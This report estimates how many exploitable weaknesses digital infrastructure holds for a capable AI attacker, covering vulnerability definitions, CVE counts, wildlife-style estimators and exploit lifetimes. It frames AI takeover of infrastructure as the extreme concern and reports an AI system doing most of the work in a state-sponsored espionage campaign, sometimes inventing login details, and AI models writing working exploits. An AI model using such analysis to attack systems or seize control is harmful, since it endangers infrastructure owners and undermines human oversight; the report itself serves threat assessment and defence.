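# How many exploitable weaknesses digital infrastructure holds for a capable AI attacker

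## What exploitable slack is and how it can be measured

Exploitable slack is all the weaknesses that an attacker could use against a given set of computer systems at a given time, whether or not anyone has found them. Much of it consists of mistakes in software, and the rest comes from stolen passwords, careless settings and deceived staff. Security specialists have long disagreed about how many mistakes software contains and whether finding and fixing them noticeably reduces the number. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems find these mistakes by the thousand and help people break into networks. The most extreme concern is sudden takeover, in which an AI gains decisive control over human institutions or infrastructure before people can respond.

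### Flaws and exploits

A flaw (or "vulnerability") is a mistake in software or its design that lets someone break its security. Most bugs don't allow this. For example, a program that prints dates in the wrong format has a bug, but nobody can use it to steal anything. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain something, such as running the attacker's own code on the target. An attack requires both finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which are separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between them in reviewing what one AI model can do.

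Some flaws may never yield a useful exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a flaw that Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, but the researchers expected that turning it into a working exploit would be hard.

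Official definitions of a vulnerability are wider than this. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, covers any conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, including those caused by configuration choices. Several definitions in NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. The narrow sense is easier to use for estimates because a programmer can fix a coding mistake once for all customers, while each organisation has to fix its own settings and passwords.

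### The life of one flaw

In this invented example, a program lets office printers accept jobs over a network. In 2012 a programmer adds code that fails to check some incoming data, and the company ships it in 2013. Nobody notices the mistake until 2019, when a criminal group finds it, writes an exploit and uses it so sparingly that no victim works out how the intruders got in. In January 2023 a researcher finds the same mistake and reports it privately to the company, which releases a fix in April. The same day, the flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. Of the 100,000 printers that run the program, 60,000 have the fix by that summer and another 30,000 by the end of 2025. The last 10,000 are in offices where nobody updates printers, and they stay vulnerable until someone throws them out.

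Most of the quantities needed to estimate slack are intervals between these dates. Code lifetime runs from a flaw's introduction to its discovery or repair, which here is seven years to the first discovery or eleven to the repair. Private lifetime, from the first secret discovery to public disclosure, is about four years. The patch gap is the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair on the machines that run the software. For a printer updated in June 2023, that is five months from the researcher's discovery, or about four years from the criminals' discovery. The researcher's discovery is also one data point for the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws found by one party that another party finds independently within a stated period.

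Until April 2023 the printer flaw was a zero-day, meaning a flaw for which no fix exists, usually because the maker does not know of it. After that, it was a known unpatched flaw (an "N-day") on every printer that still lacked the fix. Sources define "zero-day" differently, which makes published tallies hard to compare. The definition in NIST's *zero day attack* depends on whether the flaw was previously unknown. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news article on that company's threat research, uses the term for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, which would exclude a secret flaw that nobody has yet used.

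The printer story follows the model in Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which has six events: introduction, discovery, private exploitation, disclosure, public exploitation and the release of a fix. They need not come in that order. If a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, there is no private exploitation, but public exploitation still follows because every attacker learns of the flaw on the same day as the machines' owners. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix repaired.

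The start of a flaw's lifetime can also be ambiguous. The FFmpeg mistake dates from 2003, but it became a security flaw only in 2010, when someone reorganised the surrounding code. Its code lifetime is twenty-three years if counted from the original mistake, or sixteen if counted from the reorganisation.

A few practices affect how flaws are found and made public. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Bug bounties are payments that software makers offer to outsiders who report flaws. Some bounty programmes, including the one for the data-transfer tool curl, have recently shut because they received more AI-written reports than people could check, according to *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. A disclosure embargo is a period in which the finder keeps a flaw secret so that the software maker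 can prepare a fix. Anthropic waits at most 90 plus 45 days before publishing details of flaws its models find.

### Four parts of the stock

Slack has four parts, each of which needs its own kind of measurement: flaws nobody has found, flaws only attackers know, publicly known flaws not yet repaired, and weaknesses that are not code flaws. The printer flaw went undiscovered from 2013 to 2019, was known only to attackers for the next few years, and is now public but still unrepaired on 10,000 printers.

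Researchers cannot count undiscovered flaws, so they infer the number from the pace of discovery. If the same effort on an unchanging program turns up fewer flaws each year, few probably remain. If the pace holds steady, the number remaining must be large compared with the number already found. Flaws under embargo, which a defender knows about but the public does not, are simplest to count as undiscovered, because an attacker would still have to find them. There can be many of them. Mythos Preview had found thousands of potential flaws when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them.

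Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, defines the second part, an attacker's arsenal, as the flaws the attacker has found minus those that defenders have also found. Outsiders mostly learn of such a flaw when an attacker is caught using it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the 2025 cases of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix came out. That figure covers only flaws that attackers used and investigators noticed, so it misses exploits that attackers are saving for later.

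Publicly known flaws are the easiest to measure, since defenders can check which machines still run unpatched software. These flaws can last for years. In the first week of September 2026, sensors summarised by the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, recorded attackers still trying flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Chauvin points out that some older devices cannot be updated.

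Software specialists may underrate the fourth part more than any other. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In the cases to which its breakdown applies, attackers first got in through an exploited flaw 31% of the time, phishing (deceptive messages) 16%, stolen or abused credentials 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story, 6%. Mandiant's share for exploits is almost the same, at 32%, with voice phishing at 11%. But in attacks on cloud services, voice phishing came first with 23% and exploits accounted for only 6%, according to SecurityWeek's report on Mandiant's full study.

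Once inside, attackers rely on code flaws even less. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites a finding that 83% of incidents in which an intruder gained higher privileges involved no exploited flaw. These percentages describe the routes attackers took, so they tell us little about the other routes open to them. Still, a good deal of slack would remain if every code flaw vanished, and organisations are slow to clear it. Verizon found that resolving half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions on third parties' cloud accounts took almost eight months.

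### Catalogue entries, attack surface and skill

CVE counts are the most often quoted measure of slack, but a poor one, because they measure how many vulnerabilities people find and record. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026 as of mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664. Both are about double the 48,150 for all of 2025, though software did not become twice as flawed in a year.

Record-keeping is uneven. The team in charge of entries for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, gives a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security matter, normally only once the fix exists. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* justifies this by explaining that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. Linux began issuing its own numbers in February 2024, and Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of monthly counts, attributes thousands of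 entries to the practice. The total for January to April 2026 was 46% above forecast, and Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) traces the excess almost entirely to two organisations that had scaled up their reporting. Cornelißen cites an analyst at the security firm VulnCheck who attributes most of the later surge to AI-assisted searching. Totals also differ between sources. Google's researchers put disclosures at 10,740 for August 2026, while Epoch AI has 12,252 entries, but Google's figure for January is the higher of the two.

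There is a deeper problem, which a little arithmetic brings out. Slack is a stock and a CVE count is a flow. If programmers add flaws to some body of code at a steady rate, and each one survives for a certain average time, then

flaws present = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years.

If code gains 1,000 new flaws a year and each lasts seven years, the code holds 7,000 flaws at any moment, and about 1,000 come to light each year. Suppose a large AI search finds and fixes half of the 7,000 in a single year. The catalogue gains 3,500 extra entries, and the number of flaws in the code falls by half. If the number left to find stays lower because these flaws were found and fixed, that is depletion. The machines running the code benefit only when their owners install the fixes. Until then, the owners are probably worse off than before, because each new entry moves a flaw from the unfound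 part of slack to the publicly known part.

Severity ratings are a limited measure of exploitable slack. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10 and reflects factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges it requires. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. In October 2026, 1,610 of the 17,004 new entries in Epoch AI's data were critical. The score does not depend on how many machines have the flaw. It is also unsafe to ignore low scores, because attackers combine flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tested Mythos Preview, reported that it could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

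Attack surface also differs from slack. AMU Edge's *Cybersecurity Terms and Definitions* defines it as the ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. A web server open to the whole internet has a broad attack surface, but it has no slack if its code and settings are perfect. Software can also contain flaws that an attacker can't reach on a given computer. Any one computer uses a small part of the Linux source code, so many catalogued kernel flaws are irrelevant to it.

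As the engineering association IEEE explains, a flaw causes harm only if an attacker can reach it and has the ability to exploit it. An attacker's skill can change while the slack stays the same. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws from which an earlier Anthropic model had made two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview made 181 working exploits.

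Attackers are limited by time as well as skill. VulnCheck finds that they exploit only about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, and Chauvin thinks the share is this low simply because attackers have been short of labour. In 2025 makers and researchers published around 4,000 critical flaws, while the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack grew by around 240, a ratio of 17 to 1. His reading assumes that critical flaws are generally usable, which is doubtful for some of them. But if he is even partly right, the low share exploited so far is a poor guide to what an attacker with plenty of cheap labour could use.

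### One flaw on a million machines

Even a perfect census of flaws would not show how they are distributed across machines. If slack is the number of pairings of a flaw with a machine, then a million identical machines that share one flaw and a single machine with a million flaws both have a slack of one million.

In the first case, an attacker can compromise every machine by finding one flaw and writing one exploit. The flaw has enormous reach, where reach is the number and importance of the systems that one weakness, or one campaign, can compromise at about the same time. A single patch can fix the flaw everywhere, provided that a million owners install it. In the second case, the attacker gains only one machine, however many flaws it finds. Fixing 999,999 of the million flaws still leaves a way in, so the defender would do better to replace the machine.

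The cases also differ in how likely an attacker and a defender are to find the same flaw. If there is only one, any two searchers who succeed have found the same one, so a defender's search can disarm the attacker completely. If there are a million, all equally easy to find, two searchers who find one each have a one-in-a-million chance of a match, so the defender's work barely reduces the attacker's stock of usable flaws.

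In real infrastructure, one product can contain many flaws and also run inside a huge number of services, as FFmpeg does. An estimate of slack therefore requires the number of flaws in each product, the number of machines that share them, and the overlap between the flaws that attackers find and those that defenders find.

### What counts as a capable AI attacker

Here, a capable AI attacker is an AI system that can find flaws, write exploits and run intrusions with little human help. Writing exploits and running intrusions require different abilities. Chauvin separates exploit development, which an attacker can do offline and repeat until it works, from intrusion into a live network, where the attacker has to deal with whatever it finds there.

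*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early case of an AI running intrusions. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude did 80–90% of the work, from surveying networks to writing exploit code and sorting stolen data, though it made mistakes, such as sometimes inventing login details. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

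The definition covers an AI that people direct, as in these two cases, and one that acts on its own. Both would face the same slack, but an AI acting on its own would have to pick its targets and make those four to six decisions itself.

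## How many undiscovered flaws software contains

In 2014 the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) took up the question in *The Undiscovered*. If a program has twenty flaws and its maker fixes ten, attackers lose half the flaws they could have used. If it has 20,000, fixing ten makes almost no difference, and the effort of finding them was mostly wasted.

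### Sparse or dense

Dan Geer leaned towards the view that software flaws are sparse. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes his view that someone could corner the world market in them, which would be hopeless if sellers could always find more. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones greatly improves a program's security.

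Robert Graham gave a third answer on the blog Errata Security. He thought flaws were sparse enough that researchers could secure a particular program, such as the Chrome browser or the encryption library OpenSSL, by searching it hard. But he also thought the world had so much other code, changing so fast, that programmers add flaws faster than anyone fixes them. On this view, Schneier's question has a different answer for one program than for all software.

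New findings in OpenSSL have since tested Graham's example. In early 2026, its maintainers announced twelve new flaws at once, all found by the security company AISLE with its AI system (*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*). Twelve is still a small number, but it is an unusually large batch for one of the most closely audited libraries in the world. Whether OpenSSL now has few flaws left is unknown. The AI system found flaws that years of human auditing had missed, so flaws can be called "sparse" only relative to a searcher's skill. Peter Gerdes had anticipated this problem in a reader comment under Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015), where he argued that a flaw is easy or hard to find only relative to the tools of the day.

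### Arguments that there are always more

Spring thinks software flaws are "dense", by which he means that there is always another one. In mathematics, an ordered set is dense if there is always another member between any two, as there is with fractions. Whole numbers are sparse in this sense, even though they go on forever. Flaws have no natural order, so neither mathematical term strictly applies to them.

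Spring's main argument uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A procedure that labelled every state a program can reach as secure or insecure would have to determine whether the list of states ever ends, which amounts to determining whether the program stops. So no such labelling procedure can exist for all programs. Spring also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

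Spring argues that the halting problem matters in practice, even though it doesn't strictly apply to real computers because their memory is finite. A program with a network connection or a person at a keyboard can keep reading new input indefinitely, which makes it effectively unlimited. Even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, and cryptographers consider 10^77 possibilities too many to search. Even if a proof could reduce every kilobyte of that memory to a single statement, about 10^1,028,912 combinations would remain.

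These arguments show that nobody can check everything, but not that something always remains to be found. Even a flawless program has too many states to check one by one, and a single repair can rule out an astronomical number of bad states. Turing's and Rice's results apply to methods that must work on every program, so they don't prevent proofs about a particular one. Spring accepts that such proofs can remove whole classes of flaw. He leaves open whether defenders can make finding the next flaw cost an attacker more than the flaw is worth, which is the question that matters most to them.

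Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, took a more direct route and built a program with an endless supply. Their Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines of the programming language C and starts with eleven deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, varying details such as the sizes of memory blocks. After k runs the number of flaws is

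11 + 5k.

A thousand runs give 5,011 flaws, and with enough runs the total passes any limit. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that these count as separate flaws even if they repeat the same five mistakes, because the CVE rules count flaws separately when they are in separate components and each can be fixed independently. They note that OpenSSL and its offshoot LibreSSL routinely get separate entries for the same mistake. They also argue that the proof holds even if the flaws are deliberate, because a proof of existence doesn't depend on how the flaws got there.

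The proof does not settle the practical version of the sparse-or-dense debate, although they say it resolves the debate. As they acknowledge, it does not imply that any ordinary program has infinitely many flaws, and people may still be able to find and patch every flaw in a well-engineered one. The Factory's endless supply of flaws comes from a single generator, and deleting that generator stops it. Endless flaws also do not mean endless attacks, since attackers have so far used only a small share of the flaws in the catalogue.

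Formally verified software is a better practical test of the claim that there are always more flaws to find. Its developers write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program with such a proof. Fuzzing with Claude found two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside the code that the proof covered.

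Verified code can still have flaws if its specification or proof is wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) says it found three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library: two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation presented as complete. This is one side's account of a dispute with the library's developers, but Spring makes the same general point that a faithful implementation of a bad design is still insecure. A small verified component can probably get close to zero flaws, but nearly every real system connects such components to a lot of unverified code.

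### Two estimators from wildlife counts

Since theory supplies no number, Geer looked to biologists, who have long had to estimate how many animals they haven't seen.

One method is recapture. Two teams search the same program independently. The first finds 200 flaws and the second finds 90, of which 30 are also on the first team's list. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team found the same share of the whole as it did of that sample, which is 30 out of 90, or a third. So 200 is about a third of the total, and the program has about 600 flaws. With n1 and n2 for the two teams' finds and m for the number in common,

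N = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 90 / 30 = 600.

Together, the teams have found 260 different flaws, which leaves about 340 undiscovered. Biologists call this method the Petersen estimator, and the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains it using the same equality of proportions.

The removal method needs only one team, which hunts twice with the same effort and fixes what it finds. Say the first hunt finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60. The catch fell by a quarter once the first 80 were gone, so 80 must have been about a quarter of the original stock:

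N = n1² / (n1 − n2) = 80² / (80 − 60) = 320.

After both hunts, about 180 flaws remain. In Geer's own illustration, the first catch is 78 frogs and the second is 57, which implies the pond held about 290 frogs at the start.

Both methods assume that the population of flaws stays the same between counts, but programmers keep adding code. Removal also assumes that each hunt finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws. Geer adds that the population must be large enough for the second hunt to find a decent number, yet small enough for the drop to be noticeable. Recapture requires that the teams work independently and that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the other's chance of finding it.

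For software, the least realistic assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the program in the recapture example has 2,200 flaws, 100 easy to find and 2,100 hard. The first team finds 60 easy flaws and 140 hard ones, and the second finds 45 of each. If they search independently, about 27 of the second team's easy flaws will also be on the first team's list, because the first team found 60% of the easy flaws. Only about 3 of its hard flaws will be, because the first team found one in fifteen of those. The teams have again found 200 and 90 flaws, with about 30 in common, so the formula again gives 600, although the program has 2,200.

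The removal method errs in the same direction. If the first team searched again with the same success rates, it would find about 155 more flaws, and the formula would give an estimated total of just under 900.

Fewster (2015) warns that recapture results are often sensitive to differences in how catchable individuals are. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) aims only to estimate the "observable" population, which leaves out members that would hardly ever be caught. That may be a sensible goal for software, because attackers can't use flaws they can't find either, but each improvement in tools makes more flaws observable.

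The estimate can also be too high. ProofWiki's *Definition:Capture-Recapture Sampling/Warning* notes that this tends to happen when few finds match. If the two teams had shared 10 flaws instead of 30, the estimate would have been 1,800, and a few more or fewer matches by chance would change it by hundreds. Teams that specialise in different kinds of flaw would also share few finds, which would inflate the estimate.

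Spring doubts that recapture works at all for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because program outputs aren't independent, as the method requires. The first problem matters a good deal because each time someone mistakes one flaw for two, m (the number of flaws found twice) shrinks and N (the estimated total) grows.

Geer suggested ways to test the methods, which readers quoted in the comments on Schneier's post. Three or more teams could independently test the same target, or researchers could treat the patches issued for a large body of code as removals of flaws and see whether the rate of patching falls. One commenter, Xiong Chiamiov, objected that in his experience patches arrive steadily, but nearly all of them fix newly released code. If so, a steady rate would reflect the supply of new code, and the old code could have almost no flaws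 left.

The removal formula doesn't work on recent catalogue totals. Epoch AI lists 14,922 new CVE entries for September 2026 and 17,223 for November. Because the second count is larger than the first, the formula gives a negative number of flaws. This result is a sign that the searching, the recording or the code changed between the two months, and it can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left.

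### Flaws per thousand lines of code

A cruder approach is to multiply the amount of code by a typical density of flaws. In a column for the computing association USENIX (2019), Geer assumed 40 bugs per thousand lines, based on an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50. He also assumed that 1% of bugs are security flaws, which gives 0.4 flaws per thousand lines. The security company Veracode had measured 0.1, so he considered 1% cautious.

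Llansó and McNeil, in *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, worked with much lower bug rates. Their figures come from about 9,000 software projects, sorted by how disciplined the developers' methods were. The most disciplined organisations introduced about 1 bug per thousand lines, and those two grades below introduced 4.9. Llansó and McNeil also took 1% of bugs to be exploitable. Applied to an operating system of 50 million lines, the various densities give very different totals:

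| Basis of the estimate | Flaws per thousand lines | Flaws in 50 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Llansó and McNeil, most disciplined developers | 0.01 | 500 |
| Llansó and McNeil, two grades lower | 0.049 | 2,450 |
| Veracode's measurement, from USENIX | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Geer's rule of thumb, from USENIX | 0.4 | 20,000 |

The least certain part of the estimate is the assumption that 1% of bugs are security flaws. Dividing Veracode's 0.1 flaws by Geer's 40 bugs gives a share of 0.25%, while a study of Firefox cited by Llansó and McNeil found 15%. The bug rates are also doubtful, because the 9,000 projects could report only bugs that someone had noticed. The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. A reader of Graham's post quoted an Air Force experiment in which a scan of three million lines reported one "critical vulnerability" for every 70 lines, or about 14 per thousand. Automated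 scans produce many false alarms, so that figure is probably a poor measure of the flaws in the code.

Llansó and McNeil used their totals to estimate the share of flaws still unknown. They set the number of known flaws at 86, the median number discovered per operating system per year, by assuming that makers patch flaws immediately and that new flaws appear about as fast as old ones are fixed. They estimated that between 83% and 97% of the flaws in their three generic 50-million-line systems were unknown. The exact percentages depend heavily on that assumption. All of these densities date from 2019 or earlier, before AI systems wrote much code, so they may not fit newer software.

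### What the 2026 surge adds

The CVE total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to about 28,300 entries in 2023, 39,700 in 2024, 47,800 in 2025 and 109,300 in 2026 up to 5 December.

Forecasters did not expect this many vulnerabilities in 2026. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*). It raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). At November's pace, the year's total will exceed the top of the February range.

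The yearly count of recorded flaws can double without any change in their density, so a rising count does not by itself show that flaws are dense. Suppose a program of a million lines has 100 flaws, or 0.1 per thousand lines, and searchers find ten a year. If they search twice as hard, they find about twenty. If they search as before but record-keepers start giving each flaw two entries, one for each product that contains it, the ten flaws produce twenty entries. If the maker ships another million lines of the same quality and searchers examine them just as closely, they again find about twenty. In all three cases, the code started the year with 0.1 flaws per thousand lines.

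More searching is probably the largest cause in 2026, and it extends well beyond the best-known project, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Glasswing had found more than 23,000 candidate flaws by May (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*), but Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the rest comes from many separate researchers and companies using AI tools.

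Record-keeping practices can raise or lower the number of recorded flaws. The Zero Day Clock attributes part of the growth to a rule change that let more organisations issue CVE numbers. The Linux kernel team, which assigns a number to almost any fix that might affect security, often publishes its entries in large batches after days or weeks of silence, according to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026). Other vendors may report too few flaws. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, counted 2,308 Linux entries in the first half of 2026 against 843 for Microsoft, and complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they feel like submitting. Sources can even differ on whether the count rose or fell. Between 2021 and 2022, jericho.blog shows a fall of 591 entries, while Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to a rise of nearly 4,800.

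There is also more code to search. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists the growth of software among the causes of the rise in recorded flaws. Other causes it lists include record-keepers clearing backlogs and people examining open-source projects that almost nobody had examined before.

In Epoch AI's data, the share of new entries rated critical rose from 8.3% in 2025 to 10.6% in 2026 so far. If automatic numbering of minor bugs explained most of the surge, that share should have fallen. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the organisations that report flaws usually assign the severity scores themselves.

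### The range the evidence allows

The surge gives a minimum for the number of undiscovered flaws at the end of 2025. The 2026 total already exceeds that of 2025 by about 61,500 entries. FIRST's researchers said in June that the rise did not reflect a broad decline in software quality. If that still holds, most of the extra entries describe flaws that already existed when the year began. Allowing for entries that aren't real flaws, the minimum is in the tens of thousands.

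The upper end is much less certain. Geer used a figure of 100 billion new lines of code written worldwide each year. At the densities in the table, that would mean between 1 million and 40 million new flaws a year. The total at any given time would be larger if flaws typically survive for more than a year. But Geer called the source for his line count unsubstantiated, and much of that code may run where no attacker can reach it.

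At the same densities, an operating system of 50 million lines would contain between 500 and 20,000 flaws. Heavily searched programs such as OpenSSL may have far fewer per line, and a small component with a complete proof that it meets a sound specification may have none.

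## How long flaws survive

Code lifetime helps determine how many flaws software contains, but private lifetime matters more to an attacker with a secret collection of exploits. The two can differ by decades for the same flaw.

### One flaw, two lifetimes

A recent example is a flaw in curl, a data-transfer tool that Apple has included in macOS since 2001. In June 2026 curl's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-8932, a mistake in how the tool reuses connections that could let someone get past a login check. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* traces the flaw to version 7.7, released on 22 March 2001, so its code lifetime was a little over 25 years. As far as anyone knows, nobody found it until a search that began after Anthropic's Mythos found another curl flaw in early May, which makes its private lifetime two months at most. If an intelligence agency had found the flaw in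 2005 and kept it secret, the private lifetime would have been 21 years, but the code lifetime would have been the same.

Most curl flaws are younger than this when someone reports them. In March 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, put the average age at eight years in a post announcing the previous record holder, a flaw that had survived for 24.97 years.

Such records are reliable only if the flaws are dated correctly. In December 2024 Stenberg announced a flaw that had apparently been in curl for 9,039 days, or nearly 25 years. The maintainers had blamed the wrong code change, and the flaw was much younger, according to a correction to daniel.haxx.se's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024).

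### A secret collection of exploits

The most detailed public evidence on private lifetimes comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They analysed 207 exploits that one research group, which they called BUSBY to protect its anonymity, had collected between 2002 and 2016. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a rough stand-in for a sophisticated state's arsenal.

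For each exploit, the researchers tried to establish when BUSBY had found the flaw and whether an outsider had since made it public. Three analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web, vulnerability databases and mailing lists. They counted a flaw as "dead" if anyone had described it publicly, even as an ordinary bug with no mention of security.

Ablon and Bogart classed 83 of the exploits as dead and 79 as alive. Outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 75 of the dead exploits, usually with a patch, and BUSBY had disclosed the other 8 itself. Of the 79 alive, 66 were "living", meaning that the flaw was still secret and defenders might find and fix it. The other 13 were "immortal", because the maker no longer issued updates for the product.

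The remaining 45 fitted neither group. In 21 cases, programmers had removed the flaw while rewriting code, apparently without noticing it, so the exploit still worked on older versions. Ablon and Bogart compared these to zombies. They could not determine the status of the other 24.

The average lifetime is hard to calculate because many of the exploits' lifetimes had not ended when the study did. Averaging only the completed lifetimes would leave out the exploits that lasted longest. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

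Suppose a group has ten exploits. Two die in their first year, so 80% survive it. Another two are only a year old when the study ends, so nobody can observe their second year. Of the six that remain, three die in their second year. The estimated chance of surviving both years is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Counting five deaths among the ten exploits would give 50%, because it would treat the two unobserved exploits as having survived the second year. The step-by-step method is called Kaplan–Meier estimation.

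Ablon and Bogart applied it to 127 exploits with known discovery dates, all either living or exposed by outsiders. Half lasted less than 5.07 years, a quarter less than 1.51 years, and a quarter more than 9.53 years.

Calculating the average also required an estimate of how much longer the surviving exploits would go unexposed. The estimate assumed that an exploit's risk of exposure doesn't change with age, which gives an exponential distribution of lifetimes. The resulting average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and the lifetimes of individual exploits varied far more.

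No recorded characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted a long life. The survival curves for open-source and closed-source software were nearly identical. However, the sample of only 127 exploits may have been too small to reveal real differences.

Exploits lasted much longer than they took to develop. The median time from flaw to working exploit was 22 days, with a range of 1 to 955. BUSBY finished 71% of its exploits within a month and almost a third within a week. Two Windows exploits took years because of reliability problems.

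### Five years or twelve

Ablon and Bogart also asked what share of a secret collection outsiders expose each year. They divided the 14 years into one-year windows, removed the dead exploits after each window, and took the median of the yearly percentages, which was 5.76% (they usually give it as 5.7%). With 90-day windows the figure was 0.87%, and with a single 14-year window it was about 40%. They warned that anyone who leaves out the interval can make rediscovery look rare or common. They cite earlier estimates, based on other definitions and data, that range from under 0.1% to about 10%.

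If a collection loses 5.7% of its remaining exploits every year, the share left after t years is

0.943^t.

Of 100 exploits, about 94 are left after one year, 75 after five and 56 after ten. Half are gone when 0.943^t = 0.5, which gives

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.943 ≈ 11.8 years.

At a constant loss of 5.7% a year, half the collection would survive for about 12 years, but in the survival analysis half is gone after five. The averages differ too, so the gap does not come from comparing a median with an average. A 5.7% yearly loss implies an average lifetime of about 17 years, and the yearly loss would have to exceed 13% for the average to be 6.9 years.

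The two results probably differ mainly because the calculations cover different exploits. The survival analysis left out the immortal, rewritten and uncertain cases, and about half of the remaining exploits had died. Outsiders had exposed only 36% of the full 207. The yearly windows included the rewritten and uncertain cases, so deaths made up a smaller share of the total. The yearly percentages also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 points, and a median is little affected by the few years in which many exploits died.

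For an attacker who wants exploits that work on current software, even five years may be too long an estimate. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the code changes, and neither calculation counts those losses as deaths. BUSBY's records don't quite support the developers' claim, since outside discovery ended 75 exploits and rewritten code only 21. Still, counting those 21 as deaths would shorten the lifetimes.

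These findings depend on the targets that one group, BUSBY, chose. It worked on products its customers wanted to break into, and it withheld another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. An exploit can depend on several flaws. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once any one of its flaws became public, so the individual flaws may last longer than the exploits.

A more basic limit is that the study compared a secret collection only with public disclosures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiling worry more about other spy agencies secretly finding the same flaws. The study would count a flaw as living even if BUSBY and a foreign agency both held it. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret groups could be higher than their figure, because such groups may search in similar ways. But it could be lower, because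 each tends to stop looking once it has a few exploits for a given target.

### How long flaws stay in the code

A flaw's private lifetime starts only when someone finds it, and by then it may have been in the code for years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest careful measurement of how long flaws stay in code. It covers 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, links 5,914 CVE entries to the changes that fixed them, and obtains lifetimes for 5,436 of those entries.

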